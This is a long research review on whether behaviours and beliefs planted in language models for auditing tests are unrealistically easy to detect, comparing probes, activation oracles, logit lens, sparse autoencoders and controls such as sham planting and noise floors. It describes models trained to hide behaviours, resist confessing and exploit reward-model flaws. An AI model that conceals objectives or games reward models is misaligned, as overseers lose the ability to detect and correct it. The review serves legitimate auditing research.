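# Experimental controls for testing whether planted representations are unrealistically easy to find

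## Planted representations and why they might be easy to find

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned by examining its internal workings, not only its outputs. Applied to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, it could reveal things that a model's ordinary answers do not show, such as a false belief or a hidden preference. It is hard to tell whether a method can do this, because nobody has a list of what an ordinary model has learned. Researchers therefore often train a model to hold a particular fact or behave in a particular way, then check whether the method finds it.

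This test is informative about ordinary models only if planted content resembles what models learn on their own. If planted content is much easier to find, a method can pass the test and still fail on ordinary models. There is now good evidence that the most common way of planting content makes it unusually easy to find, but it is much less clear which feature of the procedure is responsible.

### Activations, fine-tuning and model organisms

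A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors are called activations, and they change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then turn it into a usable assistant (post-training, or chat tuning). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common alternative that takes less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

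A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known property so that they can test methods on it. One widely used example has false beliefs about baking, such as that professionals set the oven to 450°F and use butter straight from the freezer. A planted representation is the internal activity that encodes such content. A natural representation encodes something the model learned in ordinary training that nobody specifically set out to teach it.

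Model organisms are useful for testing auditing methods because researchers know what was planted in them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an automated investigator look for the behaviour using different tools. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, while a technique meant to make the models more honest lowered it to 22.3%. The researchers could detect this drop only because they knew each model's hidden behaviour.

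### Two ways of planting

Most researchers plant content by training the model on text. The text can be demonstrations, which are chat transcripts in which the assistant displays the behaviour, or machine-written documents, such as news articles or research reports, that describe or presuppose the content. Training on such documents is called synthetic document fine-tuning. When all the training data concern the planted content, the training is called narrow fine-tuning. With either kind of text, the researcher chooses only the training text, and the training process determines where and in what form the content is represented in the activations.

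Whether a behaviour is planted with documents or demonstrations affects how effective a detection method appears. Among the AuditBench models with the milder form of training against confessing, tools that read or alter activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the behaviours were planted with documents. The tools made almost no difference when the same behaviours were planted with demonstrations.

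The other way to plant a representation is to supervise the internal states directly. The researcher adds a term to the training objective that pushes the activations toward a certain form, such as one where a simple classifier can predict a chosen label from a chosen layer. Training a network to contain a circuit specified in advance also belongs in this category.

Some methods fall between training on a model's outputs and supervising its internal states directly. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector and added it to the activations at one layer of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. In one task, the vector made the model prefer risky options and correctly identify itself as risk-seeking. The training signal still came from the model's output, not from labels on its internal states. But the method fixes the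 form of the planted content beforehand, because whatever the vector encodes lies along one direction.

### Methods for finding planted content

Six detection methods come up repeatedly in this research.

- A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, using examples for which they know the answer. If it also works on new examples, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers is enough to recover the property.
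- The logit lens takes an activation from partway through the model and applies the model's own final step, which normally turns the last layer's activations into predictions of the next token. The result is a ranked list of tokens.
- Patchscope inserts an activation into a separate prompt, typically one that shows a few words each repeating itself, and records which token the model predicts next.
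- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model is writing. Researchers then look at how the text changes.
- An activation oracle is a second language model trained to accept activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language.
- A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks each activation down into a small number of components, drawn from a large learned dictionary. People can often put a name to what a component responds to.

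Activation oracles are the newest of these. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested them on models that give hints about a secret word without stating it. Their oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says such scores need careful interpretation, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text.

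### Readable traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gave concrete grounds for suspecting that planted content is too easy to find. The study examined 33 model organisms built from 7 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty contained false facts planted with synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, six played the secret-word game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

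For each organism the researchers also had a reference model, meaning a version without the planted content. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the planting, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at the middle layer. They then averaged the result separately for each of the first five token positions:

mean activation difference at position j = average over all texts of (planted model's activation at j − reference model's activation at j)

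Even though they came from unrelated text, these averages contained information about the training topic. When the researchers fed them to Patchscope, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to that topic, depending on the organism type and model. For the baking model, these tokens included "culinary" and "masterful". Steering with the same vectors produced text that resembled the training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model began to write about a cozy cat coffee.

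To measure how useful this information was, Minder and colleagues gave it to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained for. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With five queries to the models, the investigator identified the broad objective (grade 2 or higher) for 91% of organisms. The best black-box investigator, which could only chat with the models, did so for 39% with 50 queries. At grade 4 or higher, which requires specific details, the figures were 30% and 1%. With no queries, the investigator could still identify the broad objective for 82% of organisms from the activation differences alone.

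For a false-fact model, Grade 2 requires only naming the rough topic, such as "something about baking." Discovering that a model was recently trained on baking documents is also different from finding how it represents the belief that ovens should be set to 450°F. The 91% therefore shows that the subject matter of narrow fine-tuning is easy to detect, but it is weaker evidence about how easily methods can recover a particular belief.

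Minder and colleagues then applied the same analysis to ordinary chat tuning, comparing the pretrained and chat versions of three models. They found no clear difference from the baselines except at one token position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant, with meanings such as "under the condition". Three models fine-tuned on images from a particular field (biomedicine, food and satellite imagery) fell in between, with a faint trace from which the investigator could sometimes still describe the training.

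The contrast is suggestive, but it has weaknesses. The researchers did not have the real chat-tuning data for the three models, so they used a public dataset instead. Chat tuning also has no narrow topic, so it is unclear which tokens should count as relevant to it, and a method that looks for topic words may miss other kinds of trace. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues cite the result as their reason for using 90% general chat data in some of the models on which they tested their oracles.

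### Candidate explanations

Chat tuning and narrow fine-tuning differ in many ways at once, so comparing them does not show what makes planted content easy to find. At least five causes are possible, and more than one may contribute.

Minder and colleagues favour the explanation that the trace comes from content every training sample shares. If all the documents are about baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing "baking" whatever the input, which adds a constant offset to its activations. To test this, they replaced the part of the planted model's activation that lies along the mean difference with the reference model's value. Predictions on the planting data got worse in all three models. On general web text, predictions improved in two of the three, as expected if the offset is a form of overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, they got slightly worse, by about as much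 as in control swaps. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on several tasks, where a LoRA add-on at one layer pushed the activations along nearly the same line for every token, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Diluting the training data with unrelated text weakened the trace in Minder and colleagues' experiments, though later results are less consistent.

Planted representations may also be easy to find because researchers train too much or too hard. Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer documents left a weaker trace but also implanted the false fact less firmly. Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA. But the strength of a planted behaviour doesn't fully explain how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) adjusted their training so that models with the same planted behaviour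 showed it in a similar share of responses to relevant prompts. Detection methods still uncovered the behaviour much more easily in some models than in others.

Planting usually comes last in training, so recency may also make planted representations easier to find. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six similar datasets in sequence. Linear probes could then distinguish items in the first dataset from items in the sixth with about 90% accuracy. After 30 further passes over all the data mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, where chance is 50%. Training one stage for longer also shifted its items in the "more recent" direction, so the effects of recency and amount of training are hard to separate. These experiments show that activations carry information about when a model learned something, but not that recently learned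 content is easier to identify.

Much planting data is machine-written and reads unlike ordinary text, which may also make planted representations easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why models trained on a planted model's outputs, instead of the original planting data, were harder to interpret. But they also planted a fixation on submarines twice, once with externally sourced data and once with synthetic data, and the synthetic version was generally harder to detect. This is the opposite of what we would expect if synthetic text simply made representations easier to find. If style matters, a more specific feature of the text must be responsible, and they have not identified it.

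The last candidate explanation is a hypothesis, and it applies only when researchers supervise internal states directly. An objective that rewards the model for making a label linearly readable favours storing that label in a compact linear code, perhaps along a single direction. Ordinary training has no such objective, so a natural representation of the same property could be more spread out. Wang and colleagues' experiments show that one direction can be enough to produce a behaviour, but they trained only a single vector, so they could hardly have found a more spread-out code.

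### Access to a reference model

Planted content can also be easy to find because whoever builds a model organism normally still has the model they started from. Subtracting the original model's activations from the model organism's removes most of what the two models share and leaves what the planting changed. This makes the search much easier without changing the planted representation itself.

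Szablewski and colleagues found that, when scores were above noise, activation oracles and the logit lens generally did better with the difference between the planted model's activations and a reference model's than with the planted model's activations alone. Access to a reference model also affected which models looked easy. For a planted preference for Italian food, oracle scores varied widely between training methods with a reference model but were about the same without one.

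The reference model does not have to be a perfect match. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model with the pretrained model it came from, so that the difference included all of chat tuning as well as the planting, and their investigator did about as well as before on the five false facts they tested. Developers often keep earlier versions like this. But if a model learned something gradually over the whole of pretraining, there may be no earlier version that differs mainly in that respect. If a comparison allowed subtraction only for the planted representation, that representation would therefore be easier to find than the natural one, even if the model encoded both in the same way.

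## Making planted and natural cases comparable

Suppose an activation oracle finds a planted false belief in most of the models that hold it, but rarely finds a belief that models picked up in ordinary training. Planting might explain the gap, but the planted belief might also be simpler, the training data might have repeated it more often, or the researchers might have had a reference model only for the planted case. A difference in ease of detection is evidence about the effect of planting only when the two cases are alike in these other ways.

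### Choosing a comparator

What a comparison can show depends first on what researchers compare the planted representation with.

One option is to compare a planted representation with a natural one in the same model. For example, researchers could plant a fact about an invented company and test whether a method finds it more easily than a fact about a real company. The model and the detection tools are then the same for both facts. Researchers can confirm from the model's answers that it has learned the natural fact, but not how many training documents contained it or when the model learned it. Differences in either could explain why one fact is easier to find.

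Researchers can trace this history in models with open training data, such as the OLMo 2 family of language models, whose entire training pipeline is also public. They can count the examples that carry a natural property, find the training stage those examples belong to, and repeat that stage without them. The repeat run also supplies a reference model, which a natural property otherwise lacks. This is practical for the later training stages of a small model. Szablewski and colleagues ran one post-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in about four hours on four H100 chips. Repeating pretraining would take far more compute. Removing a property is also imprecise, because documents that never state a fact may still imply it.

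The easiest comparator to control is the same property planted in a different way. Researchers choose the behaviour, data and test prompts, so they can hold much else fixed while they change the training method. Szablewski and colleagues make this kind of comparison. It can show that one training recipe produces content that is easier to find than another's, but it can't show how either compares with natural content, because every model in it holds planted content. If integrated training, which places the planted data inside an original training stage, makes a behaviour harder to find, that behaviour could still be much easier to find than a natural one.

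### Planted and natural circuits in small networks

With very small networks, researchers can get a natural comparator simply by training another network on the same task. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, did this for circuits, which are sets of components inside a network that together carry out a computation. Their tasks were mostly simple algorithms, such as labelling each word by whether its length is odd or even. They compared three kinds of network:

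- A compiled network, whose weights come straight from a program through a tool called Tracr, with no training.
- A natural network, which learns the task from inputs and correct outputs.
- A planted network, which learns the task while the training objective also forces chosen components to carry out the program's steps.

The planting method works by swapping activations. Run a network on an input b, but replace the activation of component V with the value it has on another input s, and write the resulting output as IntInv(network, b, s, V). Training then minimises two quantities, alongside ordinary errors on the task:

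circuit loss = mismatch between IntInv(compiled network, b, s, V) and IntInv(planted network, b, s, the components assigned to V)

strictness loss = mismatch between the correct output for b and IntInv(planted network, b, s, a component outside the circuit)

The circuit loss makes the assigned components do the program's work. The strictness loss penalises the network whenever any other component affects the answer.

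To test whether the planted networks were realistic, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, an automated method that searches for circuits, on all three kinds of network. They disabled the components that ACDC had rejected and measured how accurate each network remained, at a range of settings. The planted networks' accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with the natural networks' accuracy, averaged over five tasks, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks. For most tasks, ACDC also identified the circuit at least as accurately in the compiled networks as in the planted ones, so the way a circuit gets into a network affects how easy it is to find.

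The correlation shows that ACDC behaves similarly on planted and natural networks, which makes planted networks better stand-ins than compiled ones. These results do not show whether planted circuits are easier to find than natural ones, because nobody knows the true circuits in the natural networks, so ACDC's answers could not be checked against them.

Planting can also make a circuit harder for some methods to find. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the planted networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they passed every activation-swapping test. They suggest the small gradients could explain why two gradient-based search methods did worse than ACDC.

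One task in the benchmark has a natural counterpart in a real language model. The task is to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the planted network, swapping the activation of a typical circuit component changed the answer 99% of the time, and swapping that of any other component almost never did. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that learned the task naturally, the median rate was 1.4% for components in the circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand and 0.8% for the rest. Gupta and colleagues suggest the natural circuit may be more spread out or have more redundancy, which would fit the suspicion that planted content is unusually compact. But the difference could also arise because GPT-2 small is a much larger network that does many other things, or because the hand-identified circuit is incomplete.

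### What to match

The GPT-2 comparison has a mismatch in complexity, which can also arise when comparing facts and behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues planted false beliefs about baking that consist of eight separate claims, and also planted a single habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. If a method finds the submarine habit more easily, the reason may only be that one association is easier to find than eight claims. Researchers should therefore compare properties with a similar number of parts, and avoid comparing a behaviour that depends on context with one that appears everywhere.

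Frequency matters because a model trained on a fact thousands of times may encode it differently from one trained on it ten times. Both the number of training examples that carry the property and their share of the data are relevant. In narrow fine-tuning, these examples are usually few but make up 100% of the data, while a natural fact might appear in many more examples that make up a tiny share.

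Planted and natural cases also need to match in when the model learned them, since planting normally comes last. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that probes can tell early-learned items from late-learned ones, so a method could detect planted content only because the model learned it recently. Researchers can choose a natural property that the model learned late, or plant the content earlier.

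Behavioural strength is the most obvious thing to match. If one model shows a behaviour in 80% of relevant responses and another in 10%, the first will probably be easier to catch whatever its activations look like.

Researchers cannot match all of these at once, because some depend on others. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, 368 preference pairs gave OLMo 2 about the same tendency to mention submarines as 1,040 demonstrations did, so matching the strength of the behaviour required different amounts of training. Which property to hold fixed therefore depends on the explanation being tested. A study of whether strong behaviour makes content easy to find should vary strength and keep the training method the same, while a study of training methods should keep strength the same.

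### AuditBench and unmatched strength

AuditBench illustrates why unmatched comparisons are hard to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues found that audit success varied greatly with how they trained the model. Averaged across tools, their investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models planted with documents and given the milder training against confessing, but in 22.2% of runs on models planted with demonstrations and given the stronger training.

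They measured the strength of each model's behaviour with an automated pipeline that generated 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, and a language model scored each response from 0 to 10. Every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama 3.3 70B did. But, as Szablewski and colleagues point out, they did not adjust the training so that different methods produced equally strong behaviour.

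The document-trained and demonstration-trained models differed in other ways too. The former were trained on 40,000 documents, all describing evaluations of a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. The latter were trained on 6,000 transcripts, half of which were ordinary conversations. The document-trained models also confessed more readily, even after being trained not to. Some tools suited one kind of training. The best tool has the model continue pieces of raw text, which resembles training on documents. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with the milder training.

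We cannot use the gap between 51.3% and 22.2% to measure how much easier documents make it to find a planted representation. This is not a flaw in AuditBench as a benchmark, since its purpose is to give auditors a varied set of targets.

### Matching expression rates

Szablewski and colleagues tried to remove the effect of behavioural strength. They planted three behaviours in two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B: the false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and the submarine habit. They trained the models on documents, demonstrations or preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and direct preference optimisation makes the better one more likely relative to the other. They used each type of data with and without unrelated data mixed in, which gave six variants, and a seventh used integrated training. The study covers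 61 models trained in these ways, plus 96 trained on the responses of another model that already showed the behaviour.

The researchers defined the expression rate as follows:

expression rate = responses that show the behaviour ÷ all responses to relevant prompts

They measured it on 435 prompts kept out of training, using a language model to judge one response per prompt. The judge agreed with the labels on 88.6% to 99.2% of labelled examples, depending on the behaviour. They then adjusted the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) and the amount of training data until the variants of each behaviour had similar rates on a separate set of validation prompts.

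On the test prompts, the variants were within 6 percentage points of the integrated model for the same behaviour. The stated exception is the OLMo baking models trained on documents, at 24.4% and 23.4% against 30.6%. Some follow-up runs also differed by more than 6 points. In one repeat of the baking experiment, a variant reached 24.1% and the integrated model 33.6%. In a set of submarine models trained on regenerated data, the corresponding figures were 80.7% and 73.6%. Each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so sampling noise could explain the smaller gaps but probably not the 9.5-point gap in the repeated baking experiment.

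A fixed limit in percentage points is also looser for rare behaviours. Expression rates for the OLMo models with the Italian food preference ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%, compared with 3.0% for the original model. Planting therefore raised the rate by almost twice as much in the strongest variant as in the weakest. A limit on the ratio between these increases would be stricter.

Two further checks tested for behaviour that equal expression rates could hide. The first measured leakage, where a model shows the behaviour when it should not. On 1,000 general prompts, the trained models in the main results leaked in 0.14% of responses on average and 1.0% at most. The second was black-box screening, in which a language model that did not know the planted behaviour read ordinary responses and guessed what was unusual about the model that wrote them. Its guesses were nearly always wrong, except for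 the OLMo submarine models trained on documents. The researchers excluded those models and their Gemma counterparts from the main results, because a detection method could score well on them by revealing only what the outputs already showed.

Large differences remained after these steps. The table gives Szablewski and colleagues' results for three OLMo submarine models whose training data had no unrelated text mixed in. The last two columns come from the logit lens at the final layer. A judge marked which of the top 100 tokens related to the planted behaviour, and each figure is the total probability of the marked tokens, averaged over 35 token positions.

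| Planting method | Expression rate | Training examples | Relevant tokens, with reference model | Relevant tokens, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, integrated training | 80.5% | 385,283 (1.81% on topic) | 3.4% | 0.0001% |
| Preference pairs, added afterwards | 74.9% | 368 | 20.8% | 0.0003% |
| Demonstrations, added afterwards | 75.2% | 1,040 | 68.7% | 0.0012% |

When a reference model was used, the relevant tokens had about 20 times as much probability in the demonstration-trained model as in the integrated one. Behavioural strength cannot explain that difference, because the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often. The order of the models is less certain. One layer earlier, the demonstration-trained model had the lowest figure of the three (0.3%), so it would have ranked as the hardest to read based on that layer alone.

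Matching also doesn't show how much a behaviour's strength affects how easy it is to find. Behaviours with higher expression rates were generally easier to find, but they were different behaviours, so the rate may not be the reason. Szablewski and colleagues suggest training each behaviour at several matched rates, which would separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the behaviour.

### Noise floors and repeated runs

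A low detection score may mean that a method found a faint trace, or that it found nothing and the judge made a few mistakes. To tell these apart, Szablewski and colleagues estimated a noise floor, the score a method can reach when there is nothing to find. They applied the judge for one behaviour to models with a different one. For example, any credit the submarine judge gives to a model planted with a preference for Italian food must be an error.

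For activation oracles, the noise floor was between 2.7% and 6.4% at the middle layer and zero at a later one. Nearly all the errors came from one prompt about a dystopian future of intelligent machines. Many logit lens scores fell below their noise floor, so the differences between those scores mean little.

The control mattered most for sparse autoencoders. On general prompts, only one of twelve Gemma models cleared the floor, with 6.2% of its active components having labels related to the planted behaviour, against a floor of 5.7%. When the researchers used prompts on the relevant topic and no reference model, the original Gemma also cleared the floor, although nobody had planted anything in it. Without the original Gemma for comparison, the same score in a model organism could have been mistaken for a detection. The floors for sparse autoencoders are rough because each rests on only seven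 control scores.

Two models trained on the same data in different orders will also differ by chance, and one might be easier to read. Szablewski and colleagues trained the OLMo baking models with three data orderings and found that scores varied much less between orderings than between training methods, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be accidents of a single run. But the baking facts were hard to find in most variants, and scores near zero have little room to vary. Repeating the test on the submarine models would be more informative.

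### With and without a reference model

The last two columns of the table show how much a reference model can matter. For the demonstration-trained model, the logit lens gave relevant tokens 68.7% of the probability when applied to the activation difference, but about 0.001% when applied to the planted model's activations alone. Without subtraction, the logit lens found essentially nothing at the final layer in any of the three models. Researchers should therefore test planted and natural content under the same conditions, ideally both with and without a reference model.

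The choice of reference model also matters. The main results for the OLMo models use the model from just before preference training, which is a common ancestor of every variant. A second comparison used a "sibling" that had gone through ordinary preference training with no planted content. Results for oracles and steering were often similar with either reference, but logit lens results diverged widely. If researchers compared a planted representation against an ancestor and a natural one against a sibling, the choice of reference alone could produce a difference in results.

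### Sham planting

Fine-tuning changes a model even when the data contain nothing of interest. It may shift the model's style or make its activations reflect the kind of text in the fine-tuning data. Researchers measure these side effects with sham planting, in which they repeat the whole procedure with the same number of examples, text generator and learning rate, but remove the target content or replace it with something true or harmless.

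Researchers can then run the detection method on the sham model as if it were a real model organism, and any success is a false alarm caused by the procedure itself. They can also use the sham model as the reference model, so that subtraction removes the general effects of the training and leaves mainly the target content.

Different shams rule out different explanations. For a model planted with false baking facts, a sham trained on machine-written documents about assorted harmless topics shows how much of the trace comes from machine-written text in general. A sham trained on true baking facts also keeps the topic the same. An investigator would then have to name the false claims more successfully with the planted model than with the sham to show that they had found the belief and not just the topic.

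True facts are an imperfect substitute because a model that already knows them may change less in training than a model learning false ones, and this alone could make its trace weaker. Researchers can check this by comparing the overall size of the activation differences in the two models.

Szablewski and colleagues' sibling model is close to a sham for their integrated models, because both went through the same training stage and planted data made up less than 2.5% of the integrated model's examples. It is not a full sham for the models planted afterwards, which received an extra round of fine-tuning that the sibling did not. The study's noise floors partly compensate for this, since a model planted with submarines went through the same kind of procedure as one planted with Italian food, but with different content.

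### Collateral damage and leaked training text

Planting can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the target content. A damaged model might be easier to tell apart from its reference model, and it is a poor stand-in for a model that a company would release. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, reports tests of three public collections of model organisms, including AuditBench.

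The tests covered general knowledge, instruction following, refusal of harmless requests, prediction of ordinary web text, and preference coherence, a measure of how consistent a model's choices are. Most models kept their scores on general knowledge, but nearly all had less coherent preferences, followed instructions less well, and predicted web text less accurately than the models they came from. No model stayed close to its original on every test. One AuditBench model based on Qwen3 14B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, went from using its reasoning format correctly every time to doing so 56% of the time.

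Arcadia Alignment also found that models leaked their training text. The team collected 18,584 completions from the document-trained Qwen models in AuditBench, without the usual system prompt telling the model that it is PRISM-4. Of these, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those, or roughly 3% of all completions, also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. For example, when asked what had inspired the author of a book, a model with planted flattery replied that it was PRISM-4's communication patterns, including its habit of personal praise.

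Commenters on the note disputed how much damage it shows. One of AuditBench's creators said they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new chat format that left it out, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning. Their main results came from the Llama models. Another commenter argued that predicting web text is a poor test for a chat model, that the drops in general knowledge were small, and that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. This commenter thought that the loss of preference coherence may be real, but that the models are better described as having behaviours too conspicuous for testing auditors.

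These objections weaken the case for general damage, but they do not explain the leaks, which matter more for detection. If a model brings up its planted content unprompted, an investigator can easily find that content without examining the model's activations. A third commenter, from a small independent team, reported similar leaks in many other public model organisms. The team's tool generates many completions and selects those to which the model organism assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. In the team's then-unpublished results, an auditor with this tool identified the hidden behaviour in AuditBench models 73% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests.

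The 15.2% figure comes from the Qwen models, so it may not hold for the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results. But it does show that a leakage check should cover more than the planted behaviour. A model can mention PRISM-4 without flattering anyone, and a check for flattery alone would miss this. Researchers also need to search responses to unrelated prompts for names and phrases from the planting data.

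## Planting during earlier stages of training

Ordinary models learn most of what they know during pretraining, well before researchers usually plant anything. If this difference in timing makes planted content easier to find, researchers could build more realistic model organisms by planting earlier.

### Timing and dilution

Researchers can vary when a model sees planted data separately from dilution, which is how much other text the data is mixed with. They could fine-tune a finished model on a mixture in which only 1% of the text is planted, or interrupt pretraining halfway and train only on planted documents for a while. In practice, timing and dilution usually change together, because moving documents into pretraining also mixes them with a huge amount of other text. If the content then becomes harder to find, either change could be the reason.

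Planting content earlier means the model learns it while many of its other representations are still forming, so they can develop together. The model also goes through more training afterwards, which may weaken or reorganise the planted content. An experiment that only compares early with late planting can't separate these two effects.

Late learning also occurs in ordinary pretraining. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model could recall over the course of pretraining. The model acquired some knowledge in the first 20,000 training steps, but it learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000. It also forgot facts along the way, including some of the most frequent ones. The facts learned in the last 20,000 steps could provide the match in timing discussed earlier.

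### A late trace against all of chat tuning

One reason to suspect timing is that late planting can stand out even against a much larger change to the model. As noted earlier, the investigator used by Minder and colleagues did about as well when the reference was the pretrained model instead of the chat model. Because their method averages differences over the same texts, this comparison is a simple sum:

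mean difference (planted − pretrained) = mean difference (chat − pretrained) + mean difference (planted − chat)

The last term is the trace of the planting. Using the older reference model leaves this trace in place and adds any offset that chat tuning produced, which could have masked it. The trace became less pronounced but stayed readable in the two models tested, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family.

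Minder and colleagues conclude that late, narrow training dominates the activation difference. They connect this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. But the planting was both late and narrow in every model they compared, so the result doesn't show which matters. Changing the reference model also doesn't change when the planting happened. To test timing, researchers would have to plant the same documents before chat tuning and see whether the trace is still as readable afterwards.

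### Four ways to plant earlier

Researchers have four main options, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

- **Simulated pretraining.** Researchers train a finished model on documents that look like pretraining text, then add further training that resembles post-training.
- **Integration into post-training.** They repeat one of the model's original post-training stages with some of its data altered. This requires the original data and a copy of the model from just before that stage.
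- **Insertion late in pretraining.** They add planted documents to the last part of pretraining, then repeat all of post-training.
- **Pretraining from scratch.** They train one small model with the planted documents and another without them. This gives full control over timing, but the compute required makes it impractical for large models.

### Simulated pretraining

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, used the first option to give a model a hidden objective. They invented 52 flaws in reward models, the models that score an assistant's responses during reinforcement learning. One flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on machine-written documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, that presented these flaws as real.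 They then trained it on responses that exploited 47 of the flaws, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for exploiting them.

The resulting model also exploited the other five flaws, which it had learned about only from the documents. A model trained without the document stage showed much less of this behaviour. The documents had therefore given the model information that it later acted on, as real pretraining can.

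The researchers call the document stage mid-training, which usually means training between pretraining and post-training. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been through its normal post-training. The stage imitates the format of pretraining by training the model to predict plain documents rather than chat responses. It also imitates the usual order of learning, in which a model learns facts before it learns behaviour that draws on them.

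This planting method differs from how a model normally learns facts. The model was already a finished assistant, and the documents all concerned the same set of flaws. The researchers showed auditors a pretraining corpus in which only 0.01% of the documents were planted, but they had trained the model on a different mixture. The later training was also unusual because it kept rewarding the model for using the planted knowledge. Most facts from pretraining get no such reinforcement, so this training was probably less likely to weaken the content than ordinary post-training.

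The planted content was also unusually easy to find. When the researchers had the model write from an empty prompt, 2.4% of the samples revealed information about the flaws. Marks and colleagues say this technique would be unlikely to work if the information had been mixed into real pretraining. The leak occurred even though they had put a tag at the start of each training document to prevent it, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

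The replication trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, another finished chat model, on the same documents. The researchers describe this stage as simulating additional pretraining. One further difference from real pretraining is that they used LoRA, so the documents changed only a set of added weights. They then froze those weights and trained a new set for each later stage. Later training could counteract the planted knowledge but couldn't overwrite the weights that held it, whereas in an ordinary model, later stages can change the weights that pretraining shaped.

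In the replication, the researchers also measured the model's internal states, using a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents. They examined the 20 components most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One was active both when the model exploited a flaw and when it read the planted documents. In the original Llama model, the same component responded mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, so the planting seems to have used a component the model already had. Without a model that learned the same documents during pretraining, we can't tell whether earlier planting would have produced a different representation. The researchers also did not test whether an auditor who noticed this component could have worked out the hidden objective.

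### Integrated preference training

Szablewski and colleagues planted content in OLMo 2 1B by repeating preference training, one of the model's original post-training stages. They started from the public copy of the model saved just before that stage and used the original dataset of 378,301 preference pairs, altering or adding less than 2.5% of the data. They aimed to approximate what the model would have learned if its original data had happened to favour the planted behaviour.

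To find pairs on a relevant topic, they had a language model label between 7,000 and 20,000 examples. They trained a simple classifier on a set of these labels and ran it over the whole dataset. They considered four ways of changing the data:

- **Flipping labels.** Where only the rejected response shows the behaviour, swap the labels so that it becomes the preferred one.
- **Rewriting in place.** Have a language model rewrite the preferred response in an existing pair to include the behaviour. They used this method for the preference for Italian food, changing about 1.2% of the data.
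- **Borrowing pairs.** Take relevant pairs from another preference dataset and rewrite the preferred response to include the behaviour. The original version becomes the rejected response. They used this for the submarine habit, which made up 1.81% of the data.
- **Generating pairs.** Have a language model write new prompts and responses, with the two responses differing only in the planted content. They used this for the false baking facts, at about 2.4% of the data.

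They abandoned label flipping after early experiments. It works only for behaviours that the dataset already contains, and it can teach the model to prefer responses that people had rejected as unhelpful or unsafe. Of the three remaining methods, rewriting in place stays closest to the original data because it keeps the original prompts. Generating pairs allows almost any content but adds new machine-written prompts.

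The researchers compared the integrated models with models in which the behaviour was planted after preference training, at the matched expression rates described earlier. In essentially every family, for both OLMo and Gemma, the integrated model had the lowest or second-lowest score with activation oracles and with steering. An investigator using the oracles found the planted behaviour 10.8% of the time on average for integrated models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models.

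The logit lens gave one exception. Among the OLMo models with a preference for Italian food, the integrated model scored highest of the seven variants, with relevant tokens receiving 2.4% of the probability at the middle layer. This is weak evidence that integration made the preference easier to read, because scores for this behaviour at that layer were no higher than the noise floor. At the integrated model's final layer, relevant tokens received only about 0.01%.

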